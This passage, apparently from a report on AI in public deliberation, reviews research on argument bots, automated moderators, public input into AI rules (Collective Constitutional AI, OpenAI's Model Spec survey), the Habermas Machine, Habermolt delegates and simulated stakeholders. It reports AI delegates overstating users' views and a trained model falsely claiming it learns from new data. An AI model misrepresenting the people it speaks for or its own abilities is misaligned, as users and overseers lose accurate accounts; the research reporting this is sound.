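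A program could bring missing arguments into an ordinary discussion without asking people to build or read a map. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi tested such a program, ArgumentBot, in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025). They asked 66 experts from across Europe about the use of AI in healthcare, and two of the researchers sorted the answers by hand into a list of arguments.

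Groups of four or five people then discussed the subject by text chat for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with the list and picked an argument at random from those nobody had mentioned. The bot posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", followed by a short explanation. Some groups had no bot.

The researchers ran two experiments in the UK, with 1,786 and 2,611 paid participants recruited through Prolific. In the first, groups made an average of 14.7 different arguments without the bot and 16.2 with it. In the second, the average was 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on whether the bot appeared as a moderator or a participant and whether its name revealed that it was an AI. The bot worked best as a moderator, and revealing that it was an AI made no significant difference.

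These counts excluded the bot's own messages but included arguments that participants repeated from it. The bot made three suggestions per chat, and groups raised one or two extra arguments, so participants may have contributed few new arguments of their own. Repeating an argument does at least show that someone noticed it.

The bot also had drawbacks. In the second experiment, participants in groups with the bot were less likely to feel that everyone had an equal chance to contribute, although the bot had no measurable effect on how evenly they contributed. Most versions of the bot also made the discussion seem less representative. Vuk and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the bot ignored how its arguments fitted into the conversation, which is also a placement problem.

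ArgumentBot doesn't need a crowd to build a map, but only because experts and researchers had already made its list. A model could probably draft such a list now. Someone would still need to check what it left out, because the bot would never raise a participant's opinion that was missing from the list.

### An automated moderator for spoken discussion

Stanford University's deliberation platform automates a different kind of moderation. Its designers describe how it runs small-group video discussions in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Collective Intelligence for Democracy and Governance*. The software queues speakers and gives each 45 seconds. Others can interrupt for 15 seconds, and the software invites people to speak if they have been silent for three minutes. Participants vote on when to move to the next topic and on whether someone reported for abuse has misbehaved.

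Most of this needs only timers and votes, not a language model. The designers left the harder judgments to participants because they thought the available software was not reliable enough to make them. Each group usually finishes by choosing two questions for a panel of experts, and the platform doesn't build a map.

In 2020, 156 randomly selected Tokyo residents were paid to discuss solar power on the platform. Afterwards they rated statements about the discussion, such as that everyone had participated about equally. For each statement, the designers subtracted the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed, then added up the differences. The total was 339, compared with 310 and 317 for two earlier in-person events in Japan with human moderators.

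The small lead over the first of those events, held in 2012, depends on one statement, about whether the platform or moderator tried to make sure people considered opposing arguments. That statement scored about −15 in 2012 and 39 online. Without it, the 2012 event would have been ahead by about 24 points. The events also took place years apart with different people, so the results fit the designers' claim that the software performed about as well as human moderators, but they don't support a claim that it did better. The software did seem to help women speak. Women averaged 168 seconds each and men 165, whereas in 2012 women had spoken considerably less than men.

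The platform has since hosted much larger events. In 2021, nearly 1,000 people in 104 groups used it to discuss American climate policy. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) lists an event with Meta in 32 countries and another with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. Stanford's project page, *Online Deliberation Platform*, describes the aim as letting an unlimited number of people take part at once in small groups.

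One person can watch over many groups, so adding a group doesn't require another moderator. In this respect the platform scales better than any known argument map. But organisers still have to find participants. Stanford designed the platform for deliberative polls, which recruit a random sample of the public and usually pay them. A poll's size therefore depends on the organiser's budget, and these polls don't show that volunteers would turn up or come back.

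Combining the groups' questions also takes work. If 104 groups each choose two questions, the experts receive 208, and someone has to remove the repeats. A language model could do this fairly well, since it requires matching questions by meaning but not placing them in a map.

### The shift from writing to reading

The Society Library shows how far automation can reduce the work of making a map. According to Joyce, its AI-assisted maps are now ten times as large as the Diablo Canyon map, which its analysts worked on until their grant ran out. At the analysts' pace, a map that size would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

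Joyce gives no figures for the accuracy of these larger maps. They are harder to make accurate than a tree of pros and cons, because the Society Library uses more than 20 kinds of link, including "presupposes" and "makes less probable".

Automation has made argument maps easier to write, but it has not given people more time to read them. The Diablo Canyon map was already too big to display on one screen. A map ten times its size would have about 58,600 entries. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 163 hours, and checking each one for a minute would take almost 1,000 hours.

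Joyce replies that most people don't need to read the map. The Society Library can turn it into a report, a chatbot or a model for making a decision, and the map remains as a record of how the result was reached. This is a sensible use of a large map, but the reader depends on the report, and the record makes the report more trustworthy only if somebody checks it.

Academic conferences face a similar problem. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) reports that AI is producing more and more theoretical computer science papers almost entirely by itself, and that they are comparable in quality to papers at major conferences. Reviewers have to assess all of these papers. For 2027, ICLR, a machine-learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers each, or to one paper if they had never published at a major conference in the field.

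AI can also help with the reading. Feige points out that it can make reviewing faster and better. A program could also check a map for broken links, missing sources and added reasons, and most of that checking probably doesn't need a human.

The comparison with conferences fails when reading is itself the purpose. A reviewer wants to know whether a proof is correct, and a program can check that for them. People deliberating about a carbon tax, however, are supposed to consider one another's reasons and perhaps change their minds. Enríquez and colleagues, who strongly support using AI in deliberation, argue that this work is slow by nature and would lose much of its value if sped up. They want AI to make information easier to access and leave the thinking to people.

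More text could also make participants less likely to look at one another's ideas. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, found that when a site has too many posts, people add their own ideas without looking at anyone else's. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that language models could flood deliberations with text. An argument map should cope with this better than a forum, at least if the matching works, because a hundred rewordings of one objection would become a single entry. But a model can just as easily write a hundred different weak objections, and each of those would still need its own entry.

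### Whether AI-built maps have found lasting users

Behrendt and colleagues identified 36 tasks that software could do to improve online discussion, and 23 tools that already use AI for some of them. They left out getting people to take part, because that comes before there is any text for a program to work on. Even with excellent software, a map stays empty until people contribute, so the cold-start problem remains.

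AI might even discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. ArgumentBot's participants didn't seem to mind the label, but they had already agreed to take part and were being paid. The two results are compatible, since people may avoid signing up for an AI-assisted discussion but behave normally once they are in one.

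By late 2026, no AI-built argument map was known to have attracted a large, returning public audience. This is only weak evidence against such maps, because good automated mapping is a few years old and few groups have tried it in public. But the record of earlier projects gives little reason to expect that users will come once maps are easy to make. Scott Alexander's post on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) mentions a dozen failed projects to improve debate. Joyce, who has built or looked at about 168, agrees with him about most of them.

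The Society Library's users are mainly institutions. Joyce mentions a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions, a senator, a think tank and OpenAI's policy team, but doesn't say how many came back or what they did with the results. More than 30 university students have also learned its methods. Joyce would like schools and governments to make this kind of inquiry standard, but concedes that "people will only do it when forced" and adds that students can be forced to do it.

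## Public input on how AI models should behave

AI companies write rules for how their models should handle contentious requests, and since 2023 some of them have asked the public what those rules should be. These projects avoid two problems that hurt mapping platforms. They recruit participants instead of waiting for volunteers, and the company that trains the model can act on the results itself. But no company seems to have committed in advance to using the results in its commercial models.

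| Project | Participants | Who edited the input | What people gave | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Staff of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Statements and votes | A research model, then one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 to 2024 | Varied by team | The ten teams | Votes, and reasons in some cases | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work |
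| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI's researchers, with language models | Rankings with written reasons | Some wording in OpenAI's rules |
| Global Dialogues | Over 6,000 people in 70 countries | Collective Intelligence Project | Opinions and reasons | New tests for models |

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, which uses a list of written principles called a constitution. A grading model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and Claude learns to write responses like the chosen ones. Anthropic's employees wrote the first constitution. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to test what would happen if the public wrote one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024)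 describes the experiment.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though its data did not allow matching by race. Participants had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in the pilots who had done neither often submitted spam. Huang and colleagues thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about generative AI and discussing it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

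The participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is closer to the number of votes per submitted statement.) At the usual speed on Polis, casting 38 votes would have taken each person five to six minutes.

Moderators removed about three quarters of the 1,127 statements that participants submitted, leaving 275. In Gelauff's sample of Polis conversations, moderators removed 45%. The Collective Intelligence Project did the moderation alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with anything it thought a model could not do. For example, it removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no way to report anything. Models can now send emails and use websites, so companies have to decide whether a model should report illegal activity.

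The staff also wrote 21 opening statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Huang and colleagues thought these were unlikely to have affected the result much, since mainly the first few voters would have seen them. But the wording of at least nine is recognisable in the final public constitution, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's. Participants voted for these statements, so they probably agreed with them. Still, Huang and colleagues found that about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, and some of that overlap came from the statements based on Anthropic's constitution.

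The staff chose among the 275 statements using Polis's score for agreement across the two opinion groups. They set the cut-off at 0.723, equivalent to 85% agreement in each group, because this gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. The data could not support such a precise cut-off. The surviving statements had at most 139 votes each on average, which would give a score near the cut-off a standard error of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so some statements probably got in or missed out by chance.

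Requiring agreement from both groups also favours statements that hardly anyone would reject. The final 75 principles include choosing the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". They leave out two opposing statements about whether the AI should put the common good above individual liberty, because the groups disagreed. Huang and colleagues present these as conflicting public statements, but the staff had written both as examples.

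The principles that were included can also conflict. One favours going along with the conversation "without filter", while another rules out advice on breaking the law. The constitution does not rank them, which leaves the choice to the model. An argument map would have shown the conflict, but someone would still have had to resolve it.

### One statement's path to a rule

One participant wrote, "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities." This is the clearest case of a public statement reaching a commercial model, and staff decisions affected it at every step below.

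| Step | What happened to the statement | What staff decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Its author passed the screening questions | Who could take part |
| Writing | Its author added it on Polis | Which examples to show, none of which mentioned disability |
| Moderation | The moderators kept it | Whether it was a suitable rule for a model |
| Selection | Enough people in both groups agreed with it | How much agreement was enough |
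| Merging | Three people combined it with two similar statements | Which statements expressed the same idea |
| Rewording | It became an instruction to choose the most accessible response | How to turn a general wish into an instruction |
| Training | It became one of 75 principles for a research model | Which prompts to train the model on |
| Adoption | Anthropic added a version of it to Claude's constitution | Which of the 75 principles to use commercially |

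In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 blog post that lists its staff's judgment calls, Anthropic explains that moderators removed statements about what the product could do rather than what values it should have. They kept a statement asking for accessible AI, but they could easily have removed it, since someone who asks for this may want a website that works with a screen reader, which is a request about the product. The resulting rule could only affect what the model wrote.

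The merged statement read, "AI should be understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities." This is a fair summary of the three originals, but nobody voted on it. Merging also meant that an idea counted only once, even if several people had thought of it. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and was not sure it had made the right choice. The paper's table of merged statements lists the wrong originals for a principle about accepting different types of people, so readers can't use it to trace that principle.

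During training, staff used the same prompts for the public constitution as for Anthropic's. Anthropic later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. For example, a principle about disability has little effect when the two responses being compared are both about cooking pasta.

In March 2024, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reported that the company had added one principle from the experiment to its commercial models, which was that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. About half the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution, so perhaps 37 of the 75 principles were new, and Anthropic adopted one of those. By comparison, about 1 in 14 ideas on Better Reykjavik was approved, although carrying one out could cost the city a good deal of money.

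### What changed in the model

To measure the effect of the public constitution, Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in whether they used that constitution or Anthropic's own. The public's model and Anthropic's scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. Anthropic's model led by 22 Elo points on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of head-to-head comparisons. The blog post reported no significant difference, while the paper reported this one as only just significant.

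The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, including disability. Anthropic described the difference as clear but small. The result is good evidence that changing the constitution changed the model, but weaker evidence that asking the public helped, because Anthropic's staff could have written a rule about disability themselves. The public's constitution was also longer, and over half of it encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on preventing bad behaviour.

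On a test based on opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. That would fit the public's principles, many of which required impartiality, and it would mean that a model can follow people's rules more closely while giving answers less like theirs.

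Some of the model's responses show what can go wrong when people vote on a rule without explaining it. One principle was "Choose the response that is least scary," and the model trained on it declined to tell a scary story about death. The people who agreed with this rule may only have wanted an AI that didn't threaten anyone. Another principle favoured responses that showed learning from mistakes. When the researchers asked whether it could learn new things, the model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to get smarter with more data. The other model correctly said it did not learn from new experiences. The researchers chose prompts they expected to bring out differences between the models, so such responses may have been rare.

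Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not studied how closely models trained on constitutions follow specific principles. Without such a measure, the public could write a rule and not know whether the model followed it.

### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving $100,000 each to ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so one vote may not settle a question for long. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. Most had trouble reaching people with little internet access, and a team in the Philippines found that speech recognition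 worked poorly in several local languages.

One team built a chatbot that asked people about difficult situations and summarised their values on cards for them to check. Another, Collective Dialogues, worked with American participants to write guidelines. Each guideline had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But in every session a few people strongly objected to any limit on what an AI assistant could answer, and the majority outvoted them.

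OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its own models. The team's work concerned the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes by February 2025.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt to gather public input that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking. They did not read the Model Spec, so the researchers had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to it. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements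 involved politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. The model may have partly predicted what people like, regardless of what the Spec required. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the responses without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the result would be little evidence of whether people agreed with the rules.

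The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people wanted the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading the responses by hand would become harder as the number of participants grew.

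OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally against safety policy and product plans. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, one adopted change replaced the Spec's permission for "general persuasive political content" with permission for political content written for a broad audience, regardless of the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted the model to write political content for particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

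OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about tailored political content. Someone who compares four versions of a message is unlikely to think about a campaign sending a different version to each of a million voters. But OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. Some would probably have changed their minds, and others might have suggested a safeguard. Instead, participants gave their reasons without hearing OpenAI's, and only OpenAI's reviewers weighed both. The company also did not check its final proposals with participants, so it can't be sure it interpreted their views correctly.

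### Whether the survey recorded reasons

OpenAI later released more of what the participants in this survey had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of criteria for good responses. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After language models filtered out unclear or irrelevant entries, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

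Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four criteria per prompt and fewer than 4,000 in total. A language model helped merge similar criteria and remove conflicting ones, and people reviewed the results. This process removed or merged about three quarters of the criteria, roughly the share of statements that moderators had removed in Anthropic's experiment. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

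One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion for the response was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The full dataset includes both criteria but the short version omits them, so someone who read only the short version would not know that participants had raised the question of religion.

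In a follow-up study with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined preferences in about three quarters of comparisons. The short version, with fewer criteria, predicted those combined preferences about as well as the full one, though some of the removed criteria may have mattered a great deal to a few people.

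Hitzig and colleagues describe the dataset as capturing why people prefer one response to another, but it does so only partly. The criterion "Mention how polygyny affects gender equality" explains why a participant ranked one response above another, but not why a model should bring up gender equality when the user asked about economics. Participants never saw each other's criteria, so they could not support or answer them. On an argument map, the gender equality criterion would be an idea, with the reasons for and against it underneath.

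The dataset does not commit OpenAI to anything either. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not the company's.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since begun running its own surveys every other month. It asks a sample meant to represent the world's population about a topic, and uses AI to help collect people's reasons as well as their opinions. *Global Dialogues*, which launched the surveys, argued that a small number of people were making decisions about AI that would affect everyone, such as when to release models and what principles those models should follow. More than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in the first seven rounds, or around 900 per round, according to *How the World Lives with AI*, the organisation's report on 2025. The sixth round was about AI agents that act on a person's behalf, and the eighth, in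 2026, was about how to share the wealth that AI creates.

Because Global Dialogues repeats its survey, it can show whether a result was temporary, which is useful if opinions change as often as OpenAI's grant teams found. It also has a better claim than the one-off projects to have lasted beyond its launch. However, each round depends on recruiting a new sample, so the project's continuation doesn't show that people would come back unprompted.

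Global Dialogues has no direct way to change a company's rules. Agnew, the organisation's research director, describes turning the answers into tests for AI models. An early test measures how well a model predicts what particular groups of people would say. A company could learn from it that its model misunderstands people in some countries, but a model may predict what people want without acting on it, and a company can ignore a poor score. The Collective Intelligence Project itself wrote in *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, that "usable leverage remains limited".

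### Whether consultation without power is a workable start

Defenders of these projects can argue that 1,000 people chosen to resemble the population can represent a country better than 70,000 volunteers. Better Reykjavik attracted far more people than these projects did, but they were disproportionately well educated and already politically active. Consulting a representative sample is also a large improvement on letting a few employees choose the rules.

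Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* policy memo argues that a written constitution also lets the company disclose a model's values in plain language, and that communities could use the same method to adapt a model to their needs. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) agrees that people can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the choices of workers paid to rate responses, and describes the public constitution as pointing towards a more democratic way of training AI. Anthropic also published its data and many of its judgment calls, so outsiders can find faults such as the returning examples.

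But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also warns that the method involves a kind of majority rule. Requiring both groups to agree gives minorities some protection, but only if they are large enough for Polis to identify as a group. If 5% of each group strongly opposes a rule, the rule can still score about 0.90 and pass easily. Disabled people could be in this position on a question that affects them more than anyone else.

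Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, in *Examining Constitutional AI*, question the word "constitution" and want Anthropic to cite international human rights law. The word suggests more public control than there is, because a country's constitution normally limits its government, while Anthropic can rewrite Claude's whenever it likes. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the company wrote the 2026 version with help from outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Experts can catch mistakes the public would miss, but their advice doesn't give the public any more say.

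Anthropic's instructions to participants in its experiment described the statements as rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". Anthropic trained a research model on them, but reported adding only one to the model that customers used. OpenAI likewise kept the final decision in its survey, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

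The critics are right that the public had little power in either case. Companies still need not adopt whatever a survey favours, since participants spent only a few minutes on each question and could not see every risk. Reykjavík also kept the final decision for itself, but it published what it decided about each idea it considered. Anthropic did not publicly explain, principle by principle, why it left out the rest of the public's new ideas.

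### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Some proposals would take control of the process away from AI companies. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people studies a question, discusses it over several days and makes recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would consider how fast the most powerful AI should advance, a much larger question than how a chatbot should respond to a prompt.

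Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by research institutes and civil society groups, wants local and global assemblies to be part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum separate from the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys. By September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

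Snohomish County, in Washington State, has held an assembly on the narrower question of how the county government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. They spent over 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, while participants in Anthropic's experiment probably spent five or six minutes voting. The residents therefore had far more time to hear objections and change their minds, but giving 1,000 people that much time would take 25,000 hours, not counting the facilitators' time.

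An independent global assembly would stop companies from choosing the questions and editing the answers, but its recommendations would be harder to put into practice. Anthropic could put the principle about disability into Claude because it both ran the experiment and trained the model. A global assembly would have to persuade companies or governments to act, and vTaiwan lost influence partly because officials were free to ignore it. Snohomish County has an easier task because the government that uses the AI can also carry out the recommendations.

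## Having AI write the group's view or speak for participants

Residents in Snohomish County's assembly each gave about 25 hours, which is more than most people can spare for a public question. Some newer systems take much less time. A language model writes the group's view from what people have written separately, or takes part for people who are absent. Nobody has to place a point on a map, and the result is short enough to read. But readers see the model's text instead of the contributions behind it.

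### The Habermas Machine

The best-tested system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes a text. Groups of about five people spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

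1. Opinions. Each person privately writes a paragraph, on average 65 words long, usually with reasons.

2. Candidate statements. A language model writes many possible group statements based on the opinions.

3. Predicted rankings. A second model, trained on earlier participants' preferences, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.

4. Simulated election. A social-choice rule, which turns many rankings into one result, combines the predictions. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, the top four candidates go to the group.

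5. Vote. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.

6. Critique. Each member privately writes what is wrong with the winner.

7. Revision. The model writes new statements that take the critiques into account, and the members rank those. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. This prevents near-copies, which a model easily produces, from splitting the vote. Suppose 60 out of 100 people want a carbon tax and 40 want to ban coal, but two almost identical statements support the tax. If the tax's supporters split evenly between them, each tax statement gets 30 first choices and the ban wins with 40. When the statements are compared in pairs, each tax statement beats the ban by 60 to 40.

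### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. This comparison had no critique step, so it shows only that the machine was somewhat better than trained amateurs at writing a first draft.

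The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Tessler and colleagues write in their summary that outside judges rated the machine higher for perceived fairness, but their detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority view.

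The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in the first main experiment the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a group of five, one person crossing over to the majority adds 40 points, so the eight-point rise is modest, equivalent to one person crossing over in every five groups.

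Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Groups also came closer together in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the improvement may come from having a mediator, human or machine, write a shared text.

The researchers also used software to estimate how much weight each statement gave to the minority. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of members. The first statements gave it a weight of 0.29, and the critiques helped raise that to 0.36 in the revised ones. People's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

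The team repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine cannot check facts. Tessler and colleagues expect the method to work with hundreds of people at once, but they tested groups of no more than five.

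### Re-tests and criticism

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), a paper by other researchers, reproduced the method with Gemma 2, a small general-purpose model, and varied the number of candidate statements. The method scored 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50, on a measure where lower is better. This casts some doubt on how much the simulated election adds, but the test involved no people, so it provides little evidence about how they would respond to the original system.

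In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned why participants trusted the machine. They suggested that people may have thought it objective because they misunderstood its design. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but may not have realised that its designers had chosen its goal and how it would combine rankings.

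Other critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that people become secondary to the machine. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, add that technical fixes can take the politics out of a dispute. For example, a landlord and a tenant may disagree about rent control because one would lose money and the other would save it, and a statement they both accept may avoid the subject.

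Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by some of the team, treats the machine's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject. This resolves the worry that a model would make the decision, but doesn't fully resolve the worry about vagueness, because the machine selects statements for predicted approval. Its designers could ask it to describe disagreements instead, but a specific description might still lose the simulated election to a vague one.

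### AI delegates on Habermolt

The Habermas Machine needs every participant to be present. Habermolt, a public website that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT*, gives each user an AI delegate that can take part while the user is away.

The delegate learns a user's views by chatting with them and saving what seems important in a text file, called its memory. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges its memory has enough information, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences. If a user sends it to a particular deliberation instead, it first interviews them on the topic.

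Delegates can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose statements for the whole group. Each delegate ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner. When someone adds a proposal later, the software puts it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the delegate updates that ranking. The winner can therefore change at any time unless the creator closes the deliberation.

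By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, in which 159 delegates had written 2,404 opinions, about 15 each. The trial is small, but few volunteers on any mapping platform would have written about so many topics.

Low and colleagues found that delegates often wrote similar opinions, especially when working from memory. On a scale where 1 means the same, the similarity of opinions within each deliberation averaged 0.745 for those written from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Opinions from delegates that users ran on their own software were just as alike, and longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who completed one may already have had more unusual views. Still, the most likely explanation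 is that the models filled gaps in their knowledge of a user with their own standard answer.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement and concluded that statements that represented the delegates well tended to be too vague to act on. Two AI judges gave Habermolt's own method 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practicality, and gave a single model told to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. But the judges disagreed about whether the specific statements represented the delegates. One preferred them to an ordinary summary in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%. The trade-off may be real, but this is weak evidence for it, especially as no users judged the statements.

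Users could correct anything their delegate wrote, and a weekly email showed them the delegate's action most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users with a delegate hosted on the site, eight had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their delegates wrote, or may never have checked it.

Some of the participants who did object thought their delegate had overstated their view. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The delegates' instructions may partly explain this, because they required a clear claim in the first sentence and banned "however" and other hedges. Correcting a delegate's memory affected its future opinions but didn't fix similar mistakes in past deliberations, so users with the most active delegates had the most to fix.

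### Simulated stakeholders in KITA AI

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that simulates policy debates between invented stakeholders who, unlike a delegate, have no user to correct them. A model works out who a policy would affect and gives each stakeholder a demographic profile and a set of values. The stakeholders then argue, and the program records the debate as a graph of linked arguments. Each objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and the program treats an unanswered objection as accepted.

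The Habermas Machine looks for a statement the group will endorse, whereas KITA AI treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Officials see the reasons behind each position and how each proposal fares under several value systems. This provides much of what an argument map offers, including replies, without anyone having to build it by hand. But any stakeholder the model omits at the start never enters the debate. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the output is not a public consultation and that experts need to interpret it.

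Good evidence supports that warning. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared 640 simulated South Koreans with national surveys on eight policy questions. For a typical demographic group, the simulated answers were off by 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured a policy more than another group did, the simulation got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51.

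They then simulated a 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. During the real three-day session, support for resuming barely changed, from 59.3% to 59.2% of those who took a side. The simulations ended with a majority for stopping with all six language models. The results were similar when the simulated citizens could not see one another's messages, so much of the apparent persuasion did not come from discussion. The simulated sessions were much shorter than the real one and had no experts, but those differences don't explain why the results were similar with and without discussion.

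Simulated groups may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave simulated groups the starting answers of 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle. In the two fairest comparisons, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their agreement did not indicate whether they were right.

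Jang and colleagues think simulations could still help people find arguments. For example, an official could use KITA AI to prepare questions for a public meeting. But the researchers had no way to test whether real people would make the simulated arguments.

### How governments summarise consultations

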